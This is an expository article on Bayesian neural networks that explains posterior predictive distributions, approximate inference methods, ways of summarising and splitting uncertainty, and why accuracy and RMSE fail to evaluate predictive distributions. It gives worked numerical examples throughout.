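# Bayesian neural networks and posterior predictive distributions: why their outputs are harder to evaluate than point predictions

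## What a Bayesian neural network predicts

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as a label. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights each have a probability distribution instead of one fixed value. Its output is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, averaged over many plausible settings of the weights. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) lists applications in medicine, hydrology, astronomy and aviation. According to the paper, the main reason to use a BNN is to get a better estimate of uncertainty, which is low where networks with different plausible weights agree and high where they disagree.

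Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the aim with a model fitted to a sine curve, using training inputs between −π and π. The model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every input. Outside the training range, the mean no longer follows the true curve and the standard deviation grows. Anyone can check the mean by subtracting it from the observed value. The standard deviation is harder to check because the data contain no observed standard deviation to compare it with, and much of the difficulty in evaluating BNNs comes from this.

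### One set of weights

An ordinary network that forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature has one set of weights and produces a point prediction, a single value such as 21 degrees. If the actual temperature is 23, the squared error is 4. Squared error is an example of a loss, a function that turns a prediction and an observed answer into a penalty. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss on the training data. Testing computes the same loss, or a similar one, on data not used in training.

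The last step of a neural network classifier is usually a softmax, which converts the raw scores for the labels into positive numbers that add up to one. Users read these numbers as class probabilities. A BNN also gives class probabilities, but it averages them over many sets of weights instead of using just one.

Single networks tend to be overconfident. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, observe that an image classifier's highest softmax output is typically much larger than the probability that the predicted label is correct. They attribute this to using one network when many others fit the training data but disagree about the new input.

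### Prior, posterior and posterior predictive

Let w stand for one complete setting of the weights and D for the training data. The prior, p(w), is the distribution the modeller gives the weights before seeing the data. The default is a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero, largely because its mathematics is familiar. In *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) say they know of no theoretical evidence that a Gaussian prior is better than the alternatives.

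The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed training outcomes. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct labels of two training photographs, the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The negative logarithm of that number, about 0.80, is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers are trained to minimise. Squared error arises in the same way if the modeller assumes Gaussian noise around the network's output.

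Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood and rescales the product:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The result is the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the data. The denominator, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw. Dividing by it makes the posterior integrate to one.

Ordinary training with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, searches for the weights with the highest posterior density under a Gaussian prior. Arbel and colleagues hold that the resulting network is still not Bayesian, because it doesn't average over different settings of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov treat it as a very crude approximation that replaces the entire posterior with a single setting. This would do little harm if the data left little doubt about the weights. But people often fit networks with millions of weights to datasets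 with thousands of points, and then many different settings explain the data well.

For a new input x, the posterior predictive distribution over the outcome y is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In words: take the prediction of every possible network for x, weight it by the posterior probability of that network, and add up. In practice an average over S sampled networks w₁, w₂ and so on replaces the integral:

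p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

The posterior does not appear in the second formula because the weights are sampled from it. A region of weights with twice the posterior probability supplies about twice as many of the samples.

Suppose x is a blurry photograph, the possible labels are cat, dog and fox, and S is 3. (A real application would use more, since the average of a handful of networks carries an error of its own.)

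| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled network 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Sampled network 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sampled network 3 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The average probability for cat is (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.55. Cat is the most probable label in both the average and network 1, but the probability of dog is 0.40 in the average and only 0.08 in network 1. The average also doesn't show whether the networks disagree. Three networks that each gave 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 would produce the same last row, but the uncertainty would then come from the photograph (aleatoric uncertainty) rather than from not knowing which network is right (epistemic uncertainty).

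The posterior predictive distribution averages the networks' predictions, not their weights. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, doesn't change its output, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks generally produces a network that behaves differently from both.

When the outcome is a number, each network commonly outputs a Gaussian, and the posterior predictive is the mixture of all those Gaussians, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) explains. If three sampled networks predict means of 18, 19 and 25 degrees, each with a standard deviation of one degree, averaging their densities gives a distribution with a broad peak near 18.5 and a separate one at 25, which no single Gaussian can match.

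### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

These equations follow from the basic rules of probability, but they are hard to compute. The evidence p(D) is an integral with one dimension for every weight. For a network of 100 weights, a grid with only two values per weight would have 2¹⁰⁰ points, about 10³⁰, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. Some simple models have an exact formula for the integral, but the nonlinearity of a neural network rules that out.

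Sampling methods avoid computing the evidence, since they need to know the posterior only up to a constant factor, but the posterior's shape makes it hard to sample. *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks* (Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues, 2019) describes the obstacles, one of which is symmetry. Reordering the units in a layer, or flipping certain signs, can leave the output unchanged, so every good setting of the weights has exact duplicates elsewhere. For a single hidden layer of ten units with a common S-shaped activation (the hyperbolic tangent), there are 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. Missing some of these doesn't change the prediction, because they all give the same output, but a sampler can waste steps on them or get stuck at one. Other peaks of the posterior correspond to different functions, and missing those does change the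 prediction.

In experiments by Papamarkou and colleagues, convergence was difficult even for a network with fewer than a hundred weights. No one can be certain from a finite run that a sampler has covered the posterior, and convergence diagnostics can miss the failures they are designed to detect.

### The stand-ins

Practitioners therefore work with an approximate posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle. It simulates the particle's motion with the equations of physics and records positions along the way as samples, as *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021) explains. With enough computation, the samples come from the exact posterior, so researchers often use HMC as the reference. The computation required can be very large. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used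 hundreds of TPUs (Google's specialised AI chips) to run HMC on modern networks with the full training set at every step. Stochastic-gradient sampling is a related method that needs less computation but is somewhat inexact. It computes each step from a small random batch of the data and adds noise so that the path moves through the posterior instead of settling at a peak.

Other methods replace sampling with optimisation. Variational inference finds the distribution closest to the posterior within a simple family, often one with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The Laplace approximation trains one network in the ordinary way, then fits a Gaussian around its weights, with a width that depends on the posterior's curvature there. Both methods usually describe only one of the posterior's peaks.

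Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a trained network at prediction time, repeats this many times and averages the outputs. It is simple and needs no extra training, but Arbel and colleagues warn that it changes the Bayesian model under study and cannot provide valid posterior uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of a handful of networks trained separately from different random starting weights.

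Researchers have not settled how far sampling has closed the gap. In *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training that precedes it. Their largest example samples 218 million weights in Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion. This is a position paper, and half of the experiments in its comparison come from Sommer's own group, so it probably presents the best case for sampling. Even so, they concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a high-dimensional BNN with a realistic amount of computation. They also report that making predictions with a sampled BNN can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as with an ordinary network.

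### Whether ensembles count as Bayesian

Deep ensembles began as an explicitly non-Bayesian technique, but they average the predictions of several networks with equal weight, which is the same formula as the sampled average above. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) interprets them as an approximate posterior made of spikes at several local peaks.

Wilson and Izmailov go further and call ensembles a compelling form of Bayesian averaging. They argue that the goal is to approximate the predictive integral, not to represent the posterior faithfully. Two networks sampled from the same basin (a region of good weights around one peak) tend to make nearly the same predictions, so the second adds little compared with a network from a different basin. Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a small regression problem where 200 HMC chains closely approximated the exact predictive distribution.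 An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that distribution than variational inference did, and it improved quickly as networks were added. Variational inference was badly overconfident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

The objection is that ensemble training does not target the posterior. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) points out that every member sits at a peak, so even an infinite ensemble never covers the surrounding region and does not converge to the true posterior. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) attributes the gap to the lack of the random noise that stochastic-gradient samplers add, without which nothing ensures samples from the right distribution.

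Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, give the argument a precise form. They look for the distribution Q over weights that minimises

(average loss under Q) + λ × (divergence of Q from a reference P)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, P is the prior, λ is 1 and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are), the unique solution is the exact posterior. Without the second term, if two settings A and B have equally low loss, any split of the probability between them is equally good, including putting all of it on A or all of it on B. Ordinary deep ensembles have no strictly convex objective to determine the split, so how many members end up near A depends on the random starts and the training algorithm.

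For linear models, however, ensemble members do follow the posterior, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022). Some researchers avoid the dispute. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets ensembles without a posterior over weights and links their spread to the bootstrap, the classical method of refitting a model on resampled data. Hybrids of ensembles and sampling are also common now. The experiments in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) include samplers that start from each ensemble member, so the ensemble covers the differences between basins and the samplers cover the variation within each.

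The two sides are mostly applying different standards to the same facts. An ensemble's predictions can come closer to a reference than those of methods with a stronger Bayesian justification, but more computation would not bring the ensemble to the exact posterior. Anyone who evaluates a BNN also has to choose between these standards.

### A distribution against a single draw

A point prediction can be compared directly with the observed answer. If the forecast was 21 degrees and the thermometer reads 23, the error is 2 degrees. A predicted distribution is harder to check. Suppose a model sees a blurry photograph of an animal and gives a probability of 0.55 to cat, 0.40 to dog and 0.05 to fox, and the animal is a dog. We can't tell from this one label whether 0.40 was too low. We would need to compare the prediction with the distribution of labels over all animals that could have produced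 the same photograph, and the test set contains only one draw from that distribution.

A single outcome can even favour the worse forecast. Suppose that nine in ten animals in photographs like this one are cats. Network 1's probability of 0.90 for cat is then correct, and the average of 0.55 is too low. But one time in ten the animal is a dog, and the average scores better. Pooling many test cases helps, but each case has its own input and unknown distribution, so the pooled score is little help in judging the forecast for any one case.

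An ordinary softmax classifier's probabilities are already hard to evaluate because the true distribution of outcomes is unknown. A BNN adds a second unknown distribution, the exact posterior predictive, which is what Bayes' rule would give for the chosen prior and network. Nobody can compute it for large networks. The two distributions can differ: if the prior is poor or the network cannot represent the real process, the exact posterior predictive describes the real outcomes poorly.

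### Three questions for an evaluation

Point predictions have well-established measures of error, usually squared error for numbers and the share of wrong labels for classes. Arbel and colleagues find no consensus on how to evaluate Bayesian deep learning, and they link this to the difficulty of defining the field's goals. The field has at least three aims, which require different tests.

Comparing the predicted probabilities with held-out outcomes tests whether the predictions fit new data. The score depends only on the probabilities and the outcomes, however the probabilities were produced, so an ensemble or a single well-tuned network can score best.

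To check whether the output matches the exact Bayesian answer, researchers compare it with a reference computation, usually a long HMC run on a problem small enough to allow one. This test does not use new outcomes, and doing well on it does not guarantee predicting new outcomes well, or the reverse. Papamarkou and colleagues obtained highly accurate classifications from sampling runs that had not converged to the posterior. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, left the log probability of the test outcomes, a standard measure of fit, out of their main experiments because a higher value need not mean a more accurate posterior approximation.

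Whether the predictions support good decisions depends on how they will be used and how much harm mistakes would do. Arbel and colleagues describe a benchmark built on photographs of the retina, in which the model refers the cases it is least sure of to a doctor. Better uncertainty estimates should mean fewer errors among the remaining cases. Few researchers have adopted this benchmark. In such a setting, the size of an error in a probability can matter less than whether it changes who is referred. If a clinic refers every patient whose probability of disease exceeds 0.20, a model that outputs 0.40 where 0.80 would be correct does no harm because the patient is still referred, while one that outputs 0.19 instead of 0.21 sends home a patient who should have been referred.

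## How the distribution is summarised

Few users of a BNN look at the whole posterior predictive distribution. A heating controller needs one temperature and a photo archive needs one label, so the software reduces the distribution to a single value, often with a second number for the uncertainty. Each summary loses some information about the distribution, and the best one to use depends on the consequences of a mistake.

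### Mean, median and most probable value

Suppose three sampled networks predict 2, 3 and 7 for the same input, each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The posterior predictive distribution is then an equal mixture of three bell curves. It has one peak near 2.5, where the curves centred on 2 and 3 overlap, and another near 7.

If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty for reporting a value a is

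E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (mean − a)²

The variance does not depend on a, so the mean, which is 4 here, is the best value to report. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best value is the median, which is about 3.26 for this mixture. Raising a by a small amount adds that amount to the error for every outcome below a and subtracts it for every outcome above, so the expected error is smallest when half of the probability lies on each side.

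| Reported value | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Predictive density at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (mean) | 5.67 | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| 3.26 (median) | 6.21 | 1.97 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 (highest peak) | 7.92 | 2.10 | 0.23 |

The mean, 4, has the lowest squared error. It is a compromise that avoids a very large error whichever of the three networks is right, but it is a poor guide to what will probably happen. None of the networks predicts 4, and the probability that the outcome falls within half a unit of it is about 10%, compared with 23% for 2.5.

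If the loss per unit of error is three times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high, the best value to report is the 75th percentile, about 6.3 here.

For class labels, the usual penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The expected penalty is then one minus the predicted probability of the chosen label, so choosing the most probable class minimises it. This too assumes that all mistakes are equally serious.

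The loss also determines how to measure uncertainty. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best answer, both calculated under the model's predictive distribution. For squared error, this is the variance. If the answer is a distribution and the loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the outcome, the best answer is the predictive distribution itself, and the expected loss is its entropy.

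Which of two forecasts is more uncertain can therefore depend on the loss. A forecast that gives equal probability to −1 and +1 has a variance of 1 and an expected absolute error of 1. Another gives 98% probability to 0 and 1% each to −10 and +10. It is more uncertain under squared error, with a variance of 2, but less uncertain under absolute error, with an expected absolute error of 0.2.

### Averaging against voting

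Averaging the probabilities from several sampled networks can give a different label from taking a majority vote. Suppose there are two classes, and three sampled networks give class 1 probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. The average for class 1 is 0.383, so averaging gives class 2. A majority vote gives class 1, because two of the three networks assign it the higher probability.

Jospin and colleagues describe averaging as the standard procedure, and it follows from the posterior predictive distribution. Under that distribution, class 2 is wrong with probability 0.383 and class 1 with probability 0.617. Voting does not account for each network's confidence, so a prediction made with probability 0.55 counts as much as one made with probability 0.99.

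Averaging also has a weakness, because one overconfident network can outweigh two less confident ones. If the third network had given class 1 a less extreme probability of 0.45, the average would have been 0.517 and both methods would have chosen class 1. A vote is less sensitive to such errors, but its result can't serve as a probability. Three networks that each gave class 1 a probability of 0.55 would vote for it unanimously, even though each gave class 2 a probability of 0.45.

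### Variance within and between networks

In the regression example, the total variance of 5.67 has two sources. Let μ be the mean that one sampled network predicts and m the overall mean. The distance of an outcome from m is

y − m = (y − μ) + (μ − m)

Square both sides and average over networks and outcomes. The cross term vanishes because y − μ averages to zero within each network. The result is the law of total variance:

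Var(y) = (average noise variance) + (variance of μ between networks)

The noise variance is 1. The networks' means lie 2 below, 1 below and 3 above the overall mean of 4, so the variance between them is (4 + 1 + 9) / 3 = 4.67. Researchers usually treat the noise variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between networks as epistemic uncertainty. According to Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, researchers typically split the variance in regression and the entropy in classification.

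Papers and software don't always report the same variance. The formula in the tutorial by Jospin and colleagues measures only the spread between networks, not the noise. It also divides by the number of networks minus one, a standard correction for small samples, which would give 14 / 2 = 7 instead of 4.67. The choice of divisor hardly matters with hundreds of networks, but omitting the noise still matters.

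The split can also miss disagreement between networks, because its epistemic term compares only their means. Suppose one network predicts an outcome near 0, and another predicts either −3 or 3 with equal probability. Both means are 0, so the epistemic term is zero even though the networks predict entirely different outcomes. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends an entropy split for such cases because it uses the full shape of each network's prediction.

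### Intervals for the function and for the outcome

The same two sources of variance lead to two kinds of interval. A credible interval for the mean function covers the plausible values of μ, the average outcome at a given input. A prediction interval covers the plausible values of the outcome, so it also includes the noise.

Suppose a model forecasts a temperature. For a given input, its posterior for the average temperature is a Gaussian centred on 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The 95% credible interval for the average is 20 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or about 19 to 21 degrees. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so its standard deviation is about 2.06 and its 95% prediction interval is about 16 to 24 degrees.

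More data would narrow the credible interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval could never become narrower than about 16.1 to 23.9, because the noise would remain.

Confusing the two can ruin a comparison. Suppose that this model is exactly right and that a researcher checks its credible intervals against observed temperatures. Only about 37% of the temperatures will fall inside intervals labelled 95%, and the model will look badly overconfident. A rival whose authors supplied prediction intervals could be much less accurate and still come out ahead. In a simulation where the researcher knows the true function and checks whether the intervals contain it, the mistake works in the other direction: prediction intervals contain the function almost every time and look far too cautious. Intervals built from the formula of Jospin and colleagues are credible intervals, so observed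 outcomes are the wrong test for them. (Coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals, has its own section below.)

### What a Gaussian or a single interval hides

Many programs report a mean and a standard deviation, and readers tend to picture a bell curve. For the networks that predicted 2, 3 and 7, that curve has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.38, and it assigns a probability of about 15% to outcomes between 4.5 and 5.5. The actual mixture assigns them about 4%, because they lie in the gap between the peaks.

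A single interval also hides the gap. The central 80% interval of the mixture, which leaves out 10% at each end, runs from about 1.3 to 7.5. Choosing the values with the highest density gives two separate ranges, from about 0.9 to 4.2 and from 6.0 to 8.0. Together they also contain 80% of the probability, but their total width is 5.3 instead of 6.2, and they show that the outcome will probably be either low or high. A planner might prepare quite differently for that than for an outcome in the middle.

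*Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* analyses networks whose inner weights can take only a limited set of values, so the exact posterior predictive distribution can be written as a mixture of Gaussians. In some settings, different weights that all fit the training data well produce separate peaks in this distribution. Approximations that describe only one peak of the posterior can miss these alternative predictions before anyone computes a summary.

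### Splitting the entropy

For class labels, the usual measure of total uncertainty is the entropy, the average of −log₂ p over the possible labels, where p is the label's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(average prediction) = (average of the networks' entropies) + (mutual information)

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning which network is right would reduce the uncertainty about the label. For the three networks that gave class 1 probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05:

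| | Class 1 probability | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Networks 1 and 2 | 0.55 each | 0.993 each |
| Network 3 | 0.05 | 0.286 |
| Average of the three entropies | | 0.757 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.383 | 0.960 |
| Mutual information | | 0.203 |

If all three networks had given class 1 a probability of 0.383, the average would be the same but the mutual information would be zero, so the mutual information measures disagreement between the networks that the average does not show.

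Researchers commonly interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for choosing which examples to label next, deciding when a model should give no answer, and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Variance can also be used instead of entropy for class labels. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) treats each label as a 0-or-1 outcome and splits its variance. For class 1 in the example, the total variance is 0.2364, of which 0.1808 is within the networks and 0.0556 is between them. The variance between networks is the epistemic part, and it makes up 24% of the total, compared with 21% for the entropy split. Hoarau (2026) also uses it as the epistemic measure in *Can We Trust Our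 Models?*.

### Does the split separate two kinds of uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about what to call the parts of the entropy split, though not about the arithmetic. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out that some popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, and argue that a strict division harms many practical tasks.

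Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They compare two people's beliefs about a coin. The first person considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The second believes the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The total entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits for the first person and 1 bit for the second, who has ruled out all but two possibilities. The other 0.72 bits of the first person's uncertainty count as aleatoric, although that person has no evidence that the coin is random.

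Mutual information can change when the range of plausible probabilities moves without changing its width, although they also expect epistemic uncertainty to stay the same in that case. According to figures in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), moving the range from 0.45–0.85 to 0.30–0.70 lowers the mutual information from about 0.043 to 0.039 bits.

Alamri and colleagues reply that these are consequences of choosing a logarithmic loss, not defects. Mutual information is the average distance of the networks' predictions from their mean, and a coin certain to land one way is as far as possible from the 50:50 average. Logarithmic loss also gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. The same derivation with squared error gives the variance split, which does stay constant when the range moves.

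This reply explains the numbers, but it doesn't make mutual information a measure of ignorance, and switching to variance doesn't solve the problem. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* says the variance split avoids all the violations it lists, including the failure to reach a maximum under complete ignorance. But the variance of the probability of heads is 0.083 for the person who knows nothing about the coin and 0.25 for the person who knows it has either two heads or two tails, so variance also fails to reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

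Another problem is that the aleatoric part depends on what the model has learned so far. In the three-network example, suppose more data eventually shows one of the networks to be right. If it is network 3, the entropy falls from 0.960 to 0.286 bits, a reduction of 0.674. If it is network 1 or 2, the entropy rises to 0.993. The mutual information of 0.203 is the average reduction across the three cases, counting increases as negative, and does not equal the change in any of them.

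Bickford Smith and colleagues treat mutual information as an estimate of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove, and show that this estimate can be very poor even in simple models with exact Bayesian updating. They argue that mutual information still works well for choosing which examples to label because it more closely tracks how much the next observation will reveal about the weights. In their simple models, it estimated this short-run gain better than the long-run reduction in uncertainty, though they don't claim that this always holds.

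Wimmer and colleagues found signs of the same dependence in image classifiers. They trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on growing shares of two standard image datasets. The true aleatoric uncertainty was constant, but in three of the four cases the estimate started high and fell as the data grew. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depended on the method. After training on rectangles, both kinds of model gave more uncertain predictions for random polygons, but almost all of the increase was epistemic in the Laplace approximation, while both parts rose in the ensemble. Linander, Balabanov and colleagues (2022), in *Looking at the posterior*, added noise to images and found that the apparent source of the uncertainty differed across three network architectures. Because the split changes this much with the method, it is weak evidence about the data.

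Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty, as the mutual information and as the part that more training data removes, are incompatible. The proof uses a hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two possible inputs. At input A the label is a fair coin flip independent of the bit, and at input B the label equals the bit. All the training data comes from A, and the model has to predict the label at B. The mutual information is then 1 bit and the aleatoric part is zero, yet no amount of further data from A reduces the uncertainty, although one observation at B would remove it completely.

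Defenders of the distinction answer that "reducible" only makes sense relative to a stated setup. Alamri and colleagues attribute this position to Sale and colleagues (2026), who hold that the same uncertainty may be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, depending on whether the setup allows more data, extra input features or a richer model. In Young's example, the uncertainty is reducible only for someone who can collect data at B. This answer preserves the distinction, but the formula doesn't reflect it, because it assigns 1 bit to epistemic uncertainty whether or not that data can be collected. Alamri and colleagues take the middle position that the two terms are meaningful, provided that researchers state which resource could reduce the uncertainty.

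Jiménez and colleagues argue that current methods ignore the model's bias, its systematic departure from the truth, and therefore overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows how this can happen. They generated data from two classes with a curved boundary, so they knew the true probabilities. Even with 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units were more uncertain than they should have been. More data didn't remove this excess uncertainty, so by the usual reading it was noise in the data, but wider networks did remove it.

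Despite these problems, disagreement between networks can be useful. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single network was highly competitive at declining the images most likely to be misclassified, a task that ranked images by total uncertainty. Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network at recognising images unlike the training data, a task that used only the epistemic part. This result shows that the epistemic score tends to be higher for unfamiliar images, but not that its size in bits is right. Testing the size needs other methods, which a later section covers.

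## What accuracy and squared error leave out

Most papers on BNNs report accuracy for labels and squared error for numbers, as papers on ordinary networks do. Arbel and colleagues call these scores by far the most popular choice. Both apply to a single answer, so the evaluator reduces the posterior predictive distribution to one label or number and scores only that.

### How the scores are calculated

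To calculate accuracy, the evaluator averages the sampled networks' probabilities for each test input, picks the most probable label and counts how often it is correct. Suppose there are two labels and four test photographs. Model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on three photographs and 0.49 on the fourth, while Model B gives it 0.99 on three and 0.01 on the fourth. Both have an accuracy of 75%, but A's confidence in its chosen label is 0.51 on every photograph and B's is 0.99, even on the one it gets wrong. If both models continue to be right three times in four, their confidence should be about 0.75, so A's is 0.24 too low and B's is 0.24 too high.

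For numerical outcomes, the usual score is the root mean squared error (RMSE). The evaluator subtracts the predictive mean from each outcome, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. Errors of 1, −2 and 2 degrees give √((1 + 4 + 4) / 3), or about 1.73 degrees. The formula does not use the predicted standard deviation, so the RMSE would be the same whether the model had predicted one of 0.1 degrees or 10.

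The shape of the prediction doesn't affect squared error either. The mixture of networks that predicted 2, 3 and 7 has a mean of 4, so an outcome of 2.5 gives an error of 1.5, even though the mixture's density is highest there. A bell curve centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have the same error, although it makes that outcome practically impossible.

RMSE also includes noise that no model can predict. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, even a model that predicts the true mean exactly has an RMSE of about 2. The score alone doesn't show how much of the error a better model could remove.

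Accuracy has a further weakness when one label is rare. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, where predicting that every patient will survive is 91.6% accurate but misses every death. The paper therefore reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A model that gives every patient the same risk gets only 0.5. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged.

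### Why averaging can still help

Although accuracy and RMSE use only one answer per input, averaging over networks can improve that answer. For squared error, the improvement follows from algebra. Let μ be the mean that one network predicts, m the average of these means and y the outcome. Then

(y − m)² = (average of (y − μ)² over networks) − (variance of μ between networks)

Suppose the networks predict 2, 3 and 7 and the outcome is 3. Their squared errors are 1, 0 and 16, which average 5.67. The average prediction is 4, and its squared error is 1. The difference, 4.67, is the variance of the three predictions.

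The averaged prediction therefore never has a larger squared error than the networks have on average, though it can have a larger one than the best network. This holds for any set of networks, including ones whose predictions vary far too much or far too little. So a BNN's lower squared error, compared with the average for its sampled networks, is no evidence that its uncertainty is the right size.

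Accuracy has no such guarantee. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, averaging gives the wrong label if class 1 is correct, although two of the three networks had it right. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose three networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.8 on two photographs and 0.4 on a third, and each is wrong about a different photograph. The average probability of the correct label is then 0.67 on every photograph, so averaging raises the accuracy from two-thirds to 100%. If the probabilities were 0.52 and 0.49 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the average would be 0.51 and the accuracy would rise by the same amount.

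Averaging can also correct the probabilities without changing the label. If seven of ten networks are almost certain that a photograph shows a cat and the other three are almost certain that it shows a dog, the average probability of cat is about 0.7. Each network may be badly overconfident while the average is about right. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* suggests that this happens in its HMC runs, where the probability of the true label for some test images swung between nearly 0 and nearly 1 from sample to sample. Replacing one of the seven networks with the average does not change accuracy on the photograph, because the predicted label is still cat.

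In the same study, HMC had higher accuracy and better log probabilities than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on two image datasets and one of film reviews, but it was not clearly better calibrated. On one of the image datasets, variational inference was particularly well calibrated despite being less accurate than HMC. Ranking these methods by accuracy would therefore give little indication of which stated probabilities to trust.

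Higher accuracy also does not show that the Bayesian part of the method caused the improvement. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared plain ensembles with ensembles of BNNs. Once the ensembles were large enough, the plain ones generally did as well or better on data like the training data. Sommer and Rügamer report a contrary result from a small regression task, where 35 plain networks were needed to match the log score of a single sampling chain. The methods and tasks differ, so both results can be right.

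### Two cases where RMSE and the log score disagree

The log score is the average logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that a model gave to the test outcomes. A higher score is better. Unlike RMSE, the log score depends on the spread and shape of the predictive distribution (see the next section for details). *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples in which the model with the better log score has the worse RMSE.

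The first example is a linear regression with 100,000 training points. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 25, and the average outcome equals the input. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. One model correctly uses a line through the origin but assumes Gaussian noise. The other has the correct Laplace noise, but its intercept is fixed at 0.45 instead of 0. The researchers fitted each model's slope and noise level by maximum likelihood and tested both models on 395,000 new points.

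| | Gaussian model | Laplace model |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Correct form | Wrong starting point |
| Noise | Wrong shape | Correct shape |
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.420 | −1.389 |
| RMSE (lower is better) | 1.000 | 1.025 |

The reversal is not due to chance. The standard error of each log score is only 0.002, and the 95% confidence intervals for RMSE (0.997 to 1.005 and 1.022 to 1.029) do not overlap.

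The Gaussian model's RMSE of 1.000 is as low as it can be, because it equals the standard deviation of the noise. The Laplace model's line is 0.45 too high at an input of 0, and its slope is slightly too low to compensate, so the line is about 0.2 too low at 25. These errors raise the mean squared error from 1 to about 1.05, which gives an RMSE of about 1.025.

The log score also penalises the wrong noise shape. A model that matched the true process exactly would score about −1.347. The Gaussian model scores 0.073 lower because its noise has the wrong shape, and the Laplace model scores 0.042 lower because its line is off. The Gaussian model gives too little density to outcomes very close to the line and to those far from it. The true density four units from the line is about 18 times the Gaussian density.

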